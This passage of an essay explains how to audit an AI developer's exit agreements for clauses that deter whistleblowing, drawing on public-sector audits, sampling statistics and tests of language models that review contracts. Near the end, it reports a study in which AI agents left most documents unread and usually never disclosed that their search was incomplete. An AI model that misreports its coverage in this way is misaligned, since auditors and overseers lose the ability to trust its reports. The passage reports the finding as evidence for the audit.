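Besides the agreements they received, the auditors reviewed six more from the Treasury's own files, five from Defence and one from Education. In two of the Health cases, the department supplied only the confidentiality clauses. It said it did not hold the agreements of ten hospital and other local trusts, which are separate employers.

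The Education request shows the value of a second list. Of the 18 cases, 12 came from the Treasury's records and one involved a contractual payment that needed no approval. The office learned that the other five were missing from the Treasury's list only because they were on the department's. The report doesn't give the full overlap between the two lists, so nobody can use the formula to estimate how many cases were on neither.

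The National Audit Office has published two figures for the share of requested agreements it received. Its report gives 68%, while its web summary gives "only 60 per cent". Departments supplied 44 of the 72 agreements requested, which is 61%, so the summary appears to have rounded down. According to a footnote in the report, departments confirmed that no agreement existed in five more cases, for example because the dispute had gone to a tribunal. Adding those five gives 49 of 72, or 68%. The higher figure is therefore the share of requests that departments resolved, and the report is wrong to describe it as the share of agreements received. The notes to the report's table identify only four cases without an agreement, but if there were five, departments supplied 44 of the 67 agreements that existed, or about 66%.

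Even an auditor with statutory powers had trouble getting documents. Lawyers at some departments delayed replies by questioning the audit office's right of access. A fifth department, Culture, Media and Sport, asked not to take part, and the office could not resolve this before its fieldwork ended. An auditor whose access depends on a contract with an AI developer should expect at least as much argument.

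Of the 50 agreements, 49 required the worker to keep the agreement's existence and terms confidential, and 23 banned derogatory statements about the employer. Only six, all in the health sector, made clear that the worker could still blow the whistle. The office concluded that none of the 50 would restrict workers' right to make the disclosures that British law protects. It also warned that its findings "cannot be generalised", because it had chosen the departments and cases deliberately. The sample shows that at least 23 public-sector agreements banned derogatory statements, but it can't be used to estimate the share of all such agreements that did, because an agreement with no special payment, or one whose payment never reached the Treasury, had almost no chance of being picked.

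From 30 April 2013, shortly before the report came out, the government's lawyers included in their standard confidentiality clause a sentence referring to the law on protected disclosures. The National Audit Office recommended that every agreement state that it does not affect rights under that law, that departments keep better records, and that the Cabinet Office, which oversees the civil service, issue guidance. The Treasury replied that it saw no need to collect the data centrally, since the payments came to less than £10 million a year.

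The Cabinet Office published the guidance, *Civil Service settlement agreements, special severance payments and confidentiality clauses*, in January 2015. It covers civil service organisations and their arm's-length bodies, and comes with a form for recording special severance payments and confidentiality clauses and another for requesting a minister's approval of a confidentiality clause. The Cabinet Office last updated the forms in April 2025. A future auditor could start from the completed forms instead of 5,000 emails, but would still have to compare them with payments, because an official who forgets or avoids the form leaves no record. An AI developer could adopt the same system at little cost by having its finance department refuse to pay any settlement without a completed form.

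### The State Department's questionnaire

The State Department's inspector general got a much higher response rate in a 2015 review of the department's 30 largest contractors by asking for much less. The office sent each company five questions, according to the National Law Review's *Department of State Inspector General Issues Report on Contractor Confidentiality Provisions* (2015). All 30 replied and supplied policies and handbooks.

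All 30 had some form of confidentiality agreement or policy. Thirteen required staff to tell the company if a government investigator contacted them, and five had non-disparagement terms, according to the watchdog group POGO in *Report Finds Shaky Whistleblower Support by Big Contractors*. Only six told employees that they could go directly to the federal authorities. *Are Your Policies Inadvertently Discouraging Reporting of Fraud, Waste, or Abuse?* (Sacilotto and Robinson, 2015) reports that the inspector general nevertheless judged none of the policies "overly restrictive".

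The State Department inspector general's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2015) adds that no company reported ever having enforced such a term against someone who disclosed wrongdoing to the government. That is reassuring only if the companies told the truth and knew their own history. Government Executive's *Are State Department Contractors Shortchanging Whistleblowers?* (2015) notes that the inspector general's office did not independently verify their answers.

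The answers are good evidence of the clauses that companies disclosed, because a company has little reason to invent a term that makes it look bad. But they are poor evidence that no worse clause existed, because each company chose which papers to send. A company with a form like KBR's could have sent only its handbook and code of conduct. The survey therefore supports the figure of 13 out of 30 only as a minimum.

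Three years later, the same office read the wording of one agreement and reached a much firmer conclusion. The State Department OIG's *Use of Confidentiality Agreements by a Department of State Contractor* (2018) concerns MSA Security, which won a contract in 2016 to run a centre for validating working dogs in Virginia. MSA made its employees promise not to disclose confidential information to any individual, firm or corporation during their employment and "for all times thereafter". Under the agreement, confidential information covered almost anything about the company's business that gave it an advantage over competitors, and there was no exception for reporting fraud, waste or abuse to the government.

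Since 2015, Congress had barred agencies from paying contractors that restrict such reports. The inspector general therefore found that the agreement violated federal law and that the department could not lawfully fund the contract until MSA changed the agreement. Federal procurement rules also require bidders to declare that they do not use such agreements. The 2018 report does not mention whether MSA made that declaration, but the inspector general had the agreement's text and so didn't need the declaration.

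MSA's agreement does not show that any of the 30 companies answered falsely in 2015. The report doesn't identify MSA as one of them, and the ban on funding was new at the time of the survey. A finding about one company also can't show how common such agreements were.

The office's recommendations reflected how much it knew in each case. The State Department OIG's *Review of the Use of Confidentiality Agreements by Department of State Contractors* records that, after the survey, the office asked the department to send contractors a list of best practices, a hotline poster and a link to a video. After reading MSA's agreement, the office told the department to order the company to withdraw or amend the text and notify every employee, or lose its contracts. The department agreed and said it would give MSA 60 days.

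An auditor could easily use a questionnaire to learn which documents an AI developer admits to having. The auditor would then need to obtain the texts and run the reconciliations to find any others.

An organization can also change its documents after an auditor asks for them. For its *Evaluation of Whistleblower Protection Notification to Contractor and Grantee Employees* (2023), the State Department's inspector general checked 49 of the department's contracts for a clause on telling contractors' staff about their whistleblower rights. Twelve had neither the fuller nor the shorter version of the clause. The department had added the fuller version to two others after the inspector general asked for copies, and the evaluation counted both as having it. An auditor should therefore export the contract archive, with its edit history, before asking the company for specific documents.

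## Choosing which departures to examine

An auditor with a complete list of departures still has to decide whose files to read. Software can compare the standard agreements, but an exit file may also contain letters, drafts, emails about deadlines and a record of what happened to the person's shares. At two hours a file, one auditor would need about a year to read 900 files.

Departures need their own sample because a bad clause in exit papers is less likely to be corrected later. Current employees sign promotion letters and share awards over the years, and any of these may replace an earlier bad clause. An employee signs exit papers only once, and the company has little reason to send a better version afterwards.

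People who leave often sign in a hurry. At OpenAI, some had only seven days. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal laws against discrimination at work. According to its *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*, a waiver of age discrimination claims is valid only if the worker has at least 21 days to consider the offer and another seven to revoke the signature. This rule protects only people aged 40 or over, and many of an AI developer's staff are probably younger. A signature may also be valid even if the person needed the money. The EEOC describes a case in which a woman argued that she had no choice but to sign because she supported her family and was her grandchildren's guardian, and the court held that this was not duress.

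Exit terms also vary more than hiring terms, because a worker who has a legal claim or knows something embarrassing can bargain over them. The EEOC notes that senior executives commonly negotiate their severance terms when they join, while other employees typically see an agreement only when they leave. A senior researcher's exit terms may therefore be in a contract signed years earlier.

### Dividing departures into groups

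In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the population into groups called strata and samples each one separately. According to the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the sampling standard of Britain's audit regulator, the aim is to group similar items so that each group varies less and a smaller sample gives the same precision.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on LessWrong in 2024 that the company had by default put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. An auditor sampling Anthropic's departures would therefore want to separate people who signed before the change from those who signed after, people who took severance pay from those who resigned without any, and staff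 employed in the United States from those employed elsewhere.

The relevant date is when the person signed the document, which for a hiring contract may be years before they left.

The reason for leaving affects how much the papers vary. In a mass layoff, a company usually prepares one package for everybody, so a researcher should be able to learn a good deal about the rest from a few files. American law encourages standard packages by setting extra conditions for group exits. For example, FindLaw's *EEOC Clarifies Rules On Age Discrimination Waivers* gives the period for considering a waiver as 45 days, not 21, when it is part of an exit incentive programme. Dismissals and negotiated exits are less predictable, because lawyers may have written each agreement separately.

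Safety and security staff are worth examining as a separate group because they are the most likely to know about a danger. A person's seniority and the value of their equity affect their bargaining power and how much they could lose. People who refused to sign need attention because the company may have sent them threatening letters that nobody else received, as OpenAI did.

An auditor can't stratify by all of these grounds at once. Seven grounds with only two categories each would produce 128 strata, and 900 departures would leave about seven people in each. A better design defines strata by the two or three grounds that probably matter most and uses another to sort the list within each stratum. If the auditor sorts 600 departures by date and takes every tenth from a random starting point, the sample will cover the whole period evenly. The statistician Arthur Bowley sampled houses in Reading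 this way in 1912, and *Sample survey theory and methods* quotes his remark that it is "literally the method of stratified sampling". However, the usual formula for the margin of error is only approximate for a sample taken this way.

Here is an invented developer with 900 past departures, each by a different person. The auditor defines four strata:

- 60 safety and security staff
- 90 dismissals and negotiated exits, including everyone who refused to sign
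- 150 layoffs
- 600 others, mostly ordinary resignations

A dismissed safety researcher would fit two of these strata, so the auditor puts each person in the first one that applies. The auditor should make these assignments from several records, because a company that made them could label an awkward case an ordinary resignation and so move it into the stratum where the auditor reads the fewest files.

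### How many files to read from each group

The auditor can afford to read 240 files. Under proportional allocation, every stratum contributes the same share, here 240 of 900, or about 27%.

The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, showed how to divide a fixed number of selections so that the estimate for the whole population varies as little as possible. The sample from each stratum should be proportional to the stratum's size multiplied by its standard deviation, a measure of how much its members differ:

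files from a stratum = total files × (N × S) ÷ (sum of N × S over all strata)

N is the number of departures in the stratum and S is the standard deviation. When the answer for each file is yes or no, S is about √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of files with a deterrent clause. S is zero when every file gives the same answer and is largest, at 0.5, when half the files have a clause.

Allocating by risk means concentrating on the files where a missed clause would do the most harm. The invented developer's auditor reads all 150 files in the first two strata and splits the other 90 between layoffs and ordinary resignations.

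The table compares the methods, assuming that 10% of the files in the first three strata and 5% of the files in the other strata have a deterrent clause, for a total of 60 clauses. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value if the auditor repeated the sampling many times.

| | Departures | Proportional | Neyman's formula | By risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 60 | 16 | 20 | 60 |
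| Dismissals and negotiated exits | 90 | 24 | 29 | 90 |
| Layoffs | 150 | 40 | 49 | 30 |
| Others | 600 | 160 | 142 | 60 |
| Standard error of the estimated total | | 12 people | 12 people | 18 people |
| Clauses found in the first two strata, on average | | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Neyman's formula barely improves on proportional allocation here, because S differs little between a stratum with a rate of 10% (0.30) and one with a rate of 5% (0.22). The formula helps more when the strata differ sharply. The auditor must also guess S beforehand, perhaps from a small trial sample. Neyman warned that a wrong guess can produce a worse estimate than proportional allocation, and he thought proportional allocation was the best advice for the general case.

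Proportional allocation suits an auditor who knows little about the strata or wants one sample to answer several questions. Neyman's formula is better for estimating a single overall figure when the auditor has a good idea of how much each stratum varies. In an audit of safety reporting, finding a clause that silences a security engineer matters more than knowing the company-wide share within two percentage points, so allocation by risk is probably the right choice, even though it gives the least precise overall figure.

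It would be a mistake to go further and ignore the 600 ordinary resignations, because they contain half of all the clauses in the invented company, even though their rate is the lowest of any stratum. In discussing a survey of Polish workers, Neyman similarly advised against always leaving out districts that had very few of them, since together those districts could contain as many workers as the others.

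The auditor should also sample individual people rather than whole offices. Reading every file from two offices would save travel and requests, but people in the same office tend to have similar papers, so later files would add little new information. Neyman thought it much safer to make 3,000 selections of small units than 30 of large ones.

### When to read everything

A take-all group is a stratum in which the auditor reads every file. The PCAOB tells auditors of company accounts to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk. Those items are then not part of the population they sample.

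Reading every departure file is warranted when one missed file could change the conclusion, or when a stratum is so small, or its texts so varied, that a sample would reveal little about the unread files. The 90 dismissals and negotiated exits qualify because a clause in one agreement is weak evidence of what a different lawyer wrote in another. If the company later shows that 70 of the 90 signed an identical text, the auditor could sample those 70 and read the other 20.

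A take-all group has no sampling error, but the auditor can still misread a clause or receive an incomplete file. Examining a whole group also takes time. The first two strata contain a sixth of the departures but account for 150 of the 240 files.

### Turning 21 clauses into an estimate

The auditor reads the 240 files and finds deterrent clauses in 21 of them, or 8.75%. This share is too high as an estimate for the company because the sample includes every file from two strata with high rates but only a tenth of the files from the stratum with the lowest rate.

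To correct this, the auditor weights each file by the number of departures in its stratum divided by the number of files read. The weight is 1 in a take-all stratum, 5 for layoffs (150 ÷ 30) and 10 for the others (600 ÷ 60).

| Stratum | Departures | Files read | Clauses found | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 60 | 60 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Dismissals and negotiated exits | 90 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
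| Layoffs | 150 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Others | 600 | 60 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 900 | 240 | 21 | | 60 |

The estimate is 60 people, or 6.7% of the 900. It combines 15 people counted in the first two strata with 45 projected from six files. Both the FRC and the PCAOB require auditors who project errors from strata to project each stratum separately and then add the results. Separate projections are needed here because a sample of layoffs is no evidence about resignations.

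Only the two sampled strata contribute to the standard error. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is estimated for each stratum as:

N² × (1 − n ÷ N) × p × (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of files read and p is the share of those files that contain a clause. The term 1 − n ÷ N reduces the variance as the auditor reads more of the stratum, and it reaches zero when the auditor has read every file in it (n = N).

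- Layoffs: 150² × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 29 ≈ 56
- Others: 600² × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 59 ≈ 261

The sum is about 317, and its square root is about 18 people, or two percentage points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the ordinary resignations. Finding one more clause in those 60 files would have raised the estimate from 60 people to 70.

Adding and subtracting about twice the standard error gives a 95% range of 25 to 95 people. This method assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a normal curve, which is only roughly true when each sampled stratum has just three clauses. For the ordinary resignations alone, it gives a range of minus 2 to 62 people, although the auditor has already found three. An exact calculation gives about 8 to 80. The auditor can safely report that the problem probably affects dozens of people, but not that it affects exactly 60.

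The company may object that one of the three clauses among the ordinary resignations was a clerk's one-off mistake. If the auditor agrees and counts it only once, the estimate drops to about 51. The FRC allows an auditor to treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after the auditor has done extra work to establish with a high degree of certainty that the rest of the population is unaffected.

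The three clauses may instead have something in common. If all three people left the Zurich office in 2023, the auditor should read the files of everyone else who left that office that year. The auditor should report any further clauses but not add them to the three before multiplying by 10, because the extra files were not chosen at random.

### Drawing the names

In *Boundaries of Statistical Inference*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming compares sampling to buying a container of apples after looking only at the top layer. This works if the apples are well mixed, but not if the grocer has put the best ones on top. A company that picks the files for its own audit is in the grocer's position. Even an honest personnel manager will tend to choose files that are complete and easy to find.

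The auditor should therefore draw the names with a random number generator, a program that produces its numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same list, seed and version of the program will get the same sample. But an auditor who chooses the seed freely could try several and keep the most convenient sample, and a company that knows the seed in advance could work out which files to tidy up. The following procedure prevents both:

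1. The auditor fixes the list of departures, the strata and the sample sizes, and saves a hash of the file.
2. The auditor generates a long secret number and gives the company only its hash.
3. Both sides agree to use the result of a future lottery draw.
4. After the draw, the auditor adds the lottery result to the secret number and uses the sum as the seed.
5. When the company has handed over all the files, the auditor reveals the secret number, and the company can check it against the hash and repeat the selection.

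In Python, a common programming language, the selection takes four lines:

```
import random
rng = random.Random(secret_number + lottery_number)
layoff_sample = rng.sample(sorted(layoffs), 30)
other_sample = rng.sample(sorted(others), 60)
```

The auditor should disclose the chosen names as late as possible, ideally on the morning when staff retrieve the files while the auditor watches. This leaves nobody time to add a missing page or send a former employee a corrected letter. Late disclosure can't protect the take-all groups, because the company can guess that an audit of safety reporting will include the safety team. The auditor should copy those files before explaining how the sample works, or export the whole archive at the start.

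Some files will be missing, and staff may offer the next person's file instead. The auditor has to refuse the substitute, because the missing files may be the ones with the worst clauses. The FRC allows a replacement only when the test does not apply to the chosen item, and gives the example of a properly cancelled cheque. The equivalent here would be a "departure" that was really a transfer to another office. In that case the auditor can draw another name at random from the same stratum, but should also check how many similar errors the list contains, because its total of 600 may be too high.

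When a document is lost and no other evidence can replace it, the FRC tells auditors to count the item as a failure. That is reasonable for testing whether the company keeps proper records, but less so for estimating what the lost agreements contained. The auditor should therefore report two estimates, one assuming that none of the missing agreements had a deterrent clause and one assuming that all of them did. If two of the 57 harmless files among the ordinary resignations had been missing, the estimates would be 60 and 80 people. The PCAOB also asks auditors to consider what a missing document implies about the integrity of managers and employees. For example, losing two files in an office flood is less worrying than losing the files of two people who left after the same dispute.

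### People who raised concerns

People who reported a safety problem before leaving are the most informative group. If they have stricter exit terms than similar colleagues, that is much stronger evidence of deterrence than any company-wide rate. The obvious step would be to examine all of their departures rather than a sample.

To examine the departures of staff who raised concerns, somebody has to list those people, and the list could harm them. Some will have reported in confidence, so their former managers may not know who they are. If the list leaked, they could lose a reference or a chance to sell their shares. EU law generally forbids a company to reveal who made a protected report to anyone beyond the authorised staff who handle it, unless that person consents. The list would also omit people who told only a colleague and people whose warnings the company recorded as a performance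 problem.

Asking the company for the files of people who raised concerns can help it identify them, even if the request doesn't label them. Suppose 12 of the 900 people had raised concerns, and the auditor requests their files in a batch with those of 108 others chosen at random. Before the request, a manager who knew these numbers would have put the chance that any given person was one of the 12 at about 1%. After it, the manager would put the chance at 10% for each person in the batch.

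The safest way to cover people who spoke up is to choose strata that include most of them for other reasons. At the invented developer, the auditor reads the files of all safety staff and all negotiated exits, so the request doesn't single out anyone for speaking up. The outside law firm that holds the key to the personal codes can then get the confidential list directly from whoever runs the reporting channel and compare it with the auditor's results.

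That comparison can be informative without identifying anyone. If 20 of the 150 people in the take-all groups had raised concerns, and they had eight of the 15 deterrent clauses, the rate would be 40% among them and about 5% among the other 130. The law firm would report only those two rates, with no breakdown by country or team. If only three people had raised concerns, the firm should probably publish nothing, because former colleagues could guess who they were.

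The auditor can also invite former staff to make contact through a channel the company cannot read. When Anthropic told people in 2024 that they were free to disclose having signed a non-disparagement agreement, McCandlish asked anyone with concerns to email its personnel department. Emailing the department is convenient for someone who wants a clause removed, but it identifies them to the company, so some of the people an auditor most needs to hear from may not write.

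### Choosing files on suspicion

An auditor takes a purposive sample when they choose files by judgement, perhaps because a payment looks odd or a former employee has supplied a name. This is often the quickest way to find a problem. But if 10 of 20 suspicious files have a deterrent clause, the auditor can't conclude that half of all departures do, because they picked files that were more likely to have one. The National Audit Office's sample of settlement agreements had the same limit.

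A company may offer a purposive sample that looks more respectable, a cross-section with the same mix of countries, ages and job grades as the whole workforce. Neyman examined a famous sample of this kind, chosen by the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani to preserve a representative part of the 1921 census. They picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that their averages on known characteristics would match the country's. Neyman showed that estimates from such a sample are generally reliable only if the unknown quantity has a straight-line relationship with the known ones. When he plotted average income against the birth rate, one of the characteristics they had used, the line was far from straight. Gini and Galvani thought a stratified sample of smaller areas would have given much better results.

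Matching on age and job grade also would not ensure that a sample of departures has the right share of deterrent clauses. Whether an exit agreement contains such a clause may depend on which lawyer handled it, and the company can leave out that lawyer's cases while still matching every visible characteristic.

An auditor can examine departures chosen on suspicion as well as a random sample, provided the auditor keeps the two groups separate. Suppose that, before the draw, a former employee names five people among the 600 ordinary resignations. The auditor moves those five into a take-all group, where every file is examined and has a weight of 1, and draws 60 at random from the remaining 595.

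## How many documents to read

The auditor in the last example found 21 deterrent clauses in 240 files. If another auditor read a random sample and found none, that would be good evidence that such clauses are not widespread, but weak evidence about a clause that the company gave to only a few people.

### The chance of missing every copy

Suppose the 900 people who left the invented developer each signed one exit agreement, and nine of the agreements require the signer to warn the company before talking to a government agency. To keep the arithmetic simple, the auditor ignores strata and draws 60 of the 900 agreements at random.

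The first agreement has an 891 in 900 chance of being free of the clause. If it is, 890 of the remaining 899 are also free of it, so the chance for the second is 890 in 899. Multiplying the fractions for all 60 draws gives the chance that the auditor sees none of the nine:

891/900 × 890/899 × … × 832/841 ≈ 0.54

So the auditor is slightly more likely to miss the clause altogether than to find it. For N agreements, of which K contain the clause and the auditor reads n, the general formula is:

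chance of missing all = C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula divides the number of possible samples without the clause by the total number of possible samples.

| Agreements with the clause, out of 900 | Chance that a sample of 60 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4% | 57 |
| 9 | 54% | 254 |
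| 1 | 93% | 855 |

In the last row, the chance of drawing one particular agreement is the share of agreements the auditor reads, so a 95% chance requires reading 855 of the 900.

Reading a fixed share of the files, such as a tenth, is a poor rule. At this company it would mean reading 90 files, which would miss all nine copies 39% of the time. At a company ten times larger, with 90 copies among 9,000 agreements, it would mean reading 900 files, although 294 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one copy. The PCAOB advises that population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small.

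### Why auditors often read about 60

A shortcut gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean sample. If a share p of a large population has the clause, the chance that n random draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The second line takes natural logarithms of both sides, and the third uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. An auditor who finds nothing in 60 agreements can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. The smallest sample that supports this claim is 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.0485.

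"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were 5% or more, a sample of this size would come up clean less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean the company is 95% likely to have no such clause. For a population of exactly 900, the full formula lets the auditor rule out 43 or more copies of the clause, but not 42.

In a test of controls, auditors of company accounts check whether staff follow a procedure, such as getting a second signature on payments. They first set a tolerable rate, which is the highest failure rate they would accept without changing how much they plan to rely on the control. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other evidence supports the conclusion. In its example, which uses a tolerable rate of 5%, finding no failures in 60 items is acceptable, two or more may be too many, and one is left to the auditor's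 judgement. By the usual calculation, an auditor has to read 93 items to allow for one failure and still claim a rate below 5%.

This works for payment approvals because an occasional failure does little harm. As the PCAOB points out, a payment without the required approval may still be proper. A deterrent clause does harm in every copy, so a tolerable rate of 5% would mean accepting that up to 45 people at this company are silenced. Stating the tolerable rate as a number of people would be more honest.

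Sampling also suits failures that come from a routine process, because part of the process's output is then evidence about the rest. Harmless standard agreements are no evidence about a clause that a lawyer wrote for one troublesome critic, and a sample of 60 has a 7% chance of including that critic's agreement. If the auditor can't tolerate even one such clause, a person or a machine has to read every agreement.

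Missing documents make it harder to claim a clean result. The FRC counts a lost document as a failure, and the PCAOB usually does the same in tests of controls, so two lost agreements in a sample of 60 would count as two failures. In tests of account balances, the PCAOB lets the auditor leave a missing item unexamined if treating it as wrong wouldn't change the conclusion. An auditor looking for a single clause can't rely on that exception, because the missing agreement could contain the clause.

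All these figures assume that the reader recognises the clause. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish audit regulator's version of the sampling standard, uses the term "non-sampling risk" for the chance of a wrong conclusion for any reason unrelated to sampling. If the reader spots the clause in only 90% of the copies they read, the chance of missing all nine copies rises from 54% to about 57%. The increase is small here because most of the risk comes from agreements the reader never opens.

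### Three ways for a machine to read

After grouping identical copies, the auditor may find that the 900 agreements contain only 40 different texts, which a person can read in a few days. Machine reading is worthwhile when there are hundreds of different texts or thousands of accompanying emails.

The oldest method is to search for a list of terms. It takes little effort, and anyone can check why a document came up, but it depends on the drafter's choice of words. The five terms suggested earlier, which include "disparage", would miss a clause such as "The Employee shall refrain from any statement that might lower the Company in public esteem."

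A clause classifier is a program that learns from examples which documents contain a clause. People label some documents as containing the clause or not, and the program finds patterns that separate the two groups and uses them to score the rest. A person then reads every document that scores above a threshold the auditor chooses. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) provides an early collection of such examples, with 13,101 labelled clauses from 510 contracts. Labelling takes a lot of work, and a classifier that needs 2,000 labelled documents makes no sense for 900 agreements, though it is better suited to the emails.

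A language model needs no labelled examples. The auditor describes a deterrent clause in ordinary words, supplies an agreement, and asks whether the agreement contains such a clause and, if so, in which sentence. The model can find the "public esteem" clause even if neither word is on a list.

Recall and precision measure how well any of these methods works. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, defines recall as the share of relevant documents that a review finds, and precision as the share of the documents it retrieves that are relevant. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, but low recall leaves clauses undiscovered, so an auditor should accept many irrelevant documents in exchange for higher recall.

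High recall alone proves little, since a program that flags everything has a recall of 100%. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used AI to plant flaws in real contracts and then asked four small, now outdated models which contracts were flawed. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught over 90% of the altered commercial contracts, but slightly more than half of its alarms were false.

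### How well language models read contracts

None of the published tests uses AI developers' exit agreements. The closest is probably Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (September 2026), which tested ten models on 123 non-disclosure agreements. The models had to decide whether each agreement supported, contradicted or did not mention each of 17 statements, on topics such as copying confidential information. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the human labels on 83.2% of the 2,091 judgements. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 82.4% and GPT-6 Astra 81.8%. These figures measure accuracy, which counts false alarms as well as misses, so they can't be read as recall.

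Four of the models answered one question about each of 93 agreements twelve times, under varying conditions. Taking a majority vote of three answers changed their accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Sonnet gave the same answer all twelve times for 76 of the agreements but was wrong about six of those, so an auditor can't treat a model's consistency as a check on its work.

Finding a clause is a slightly different task from judging a statement. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 commercial contracts, asking for the exact sentences that matched each of 41 clause types, including non-disparagement. When a contract contained the clause, the four proprietary models wrongly replied that it didn't in 1% to 7% of cases. The rate reached 31% among the open models, which a company can run on its own machines. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the two most accurate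 models, scored near zero on some rare types, such as uncapped liability. Newer models have replaced these ones from mid-2025, but it is still worth checking whether a model misses rare clauses, because the auditor is looking for unusual ones.

Models also have trouble with errors that depend on several parts of a contract. *ContractScrub* tests whether they can find drafting mistakes such as misused defined terms and wrong cross-references. The test has 3,014 items in 44 contracts, according to *Thomson* (2026), a report on a newer model. Only one frontier model found more than 60% of the mistakes, averaged across the categories. A model with this weakness could miss a deterrent clause that depends on a broad definition elsewhere, so the auditor should give it the whole agreement and ask separately about the definitions.

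### Why the auditor should control what the model reads

Giving an AI agent the whole archive and telling it to find every deterrent clause would be convenient. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (*MExAS*, 2026) tested this kind of request in November 2026. They built ten collections of 4,676 to 290,956 documents from law, medicine, programming and fact-checking, in which roughly one document in 20 was relevant. Each agent had to find all the relevant documents in random halves of each collection.

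The agents scored 93% to 94% on a measure that combines recall and precision when they had only 100 documents to judge. In the large collections, average recall was 62.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 69.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 81.9% for Claude Opus 5.5.

The two OpenAI models missed documents mainly because they didn't read them. They looked at a small sample, wrote search rules and applied those rules to the rest. In one run on the largest collection, GPT-6.1 Sol never saw almost 99% of the documents. In 184 of 200 runs, the final message never acknowledged that the search was incomplete. Opus 5.5 usually divided the documents among smaller models and was much more open about gaps, but it also used search rules for some collections.

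A simple program that passed every document to a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, had 80.8% recall. It cost $29, compared with $317 for Opus 5.5. Its precision was lower (43.5% against 60.9%), but a stronger model or a person can recheck what it flags.

All the agents had very high recall on one of the legal collections, 8,306 clauses from *CUAD*, so contract language was evidently not the obstacle. That collection was small enough to fit roughly within what a model can read at once. An auditor should therefore have a program send the agreements to the model one at a time, record an answer for each, and confirm that all 900 agreements have one. Even GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in the study of non-disclosure agreements, cost about nine cents an agreement, or $83 for 900 of similar length.

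An AI developer may refuse to let its contracts leave its machines, and will probably offer its own model to read them. The auditor would do better to install an open model from another developer and measure its recall before relying on it.

### Testing what the machine passed as clean

A published recall figure was measured on other documents and may not hold for this company's agreements. To estimate recall on these agreements, the auditor has people read a random sample of those the machine marked as clean, which lawyers call an elusion test.

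Suppose a model reads the 900 exit agreements and flags 100. People read those 100 and confirm a deterrent clause in 52. The auditor then samples 200 of the 800 the model did not flag, and people find such a clause in two of them.

missed clauses = 800 × 2 ÷ 200 = 8

recall = 52 ÷ (52 + 8) ≈ 87%

The estimate is rough because it rests on only two misses. An exact calculation gives a 95% range of 2 to 25 missed agreements, which puts recall between 68% and 96%. Even if the 200 had all been harmless, there could plausibly have been as many as ten missed agreements.

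The company might prefer to report that only 1% of the passed agreements contained a clause. That is accurate, but readers can't tell what share of the clauses the model missed unless they also know how many it found. If it had found only eight, the same 1% would mean that it had missed half of all the clauses.

American courts have handled disputes about such tests for years, because litigants use software to decide which documents to hand over. Ahmadia and colleagues cite *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), in which running one more search term over the documents the software had rejected cast doubt on the elusion test's reliability. Running a few new search terms over the 800 passed agreements takes little extra work. The auditor should report any misses found this way separately from the random sample.

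When a clause is very rare, a sample of the passed agreements will probably contain none that the model missed, just as a sample of 60 agreements would probably leave out a single critic's. The auditor can then borrow the method of Roy Choudhury and colleagues and plant clauses. If the auditor inserts 50 differently worded deterrent clauses into copies of harmless agreements and the model finds 46, its recall on planted clauses is 92%. This doesn't measure its recall on wording the auditor never thought of.

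The reviewers who check the machine's results also disagree with one another. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed a case study by the law firm Redgrave on 45,004 documents from the American opioid litigation. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 relevant. A generative AI tool had found 64 of those, a recall of 87.7% (95% range 77.9% to 94.2%). The older machine-learning process had a recall of 64.4%.

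The comparison was unfair because much of the new tool's apparent advantage came from disagreement between the expert and the junior lawyers. The older process counted a document only if the junior lawyers also judged it relevant, and they had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted. Without that step, the older software's recall was 97.2%, though using it that way would probably have taken too much review time.

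*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, also tested this tool, using 1,600 documents from a company's past legal matter. The tool identified relevant documents with 89% recall and 85% precision, but its results were more mixed when it was asked which specific issues a document raised. Deciding whether a clause could discourage a worker from reporting a danger is that harder kind of task. Before testing the tool, the auditor should write down what counts as a deterrent clause, have two people read the same agreements separately, and settle their differences. Otherwise, the recall figure will partly measure how closely the tool agrees with one reader.

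### Whether sampling is still needed

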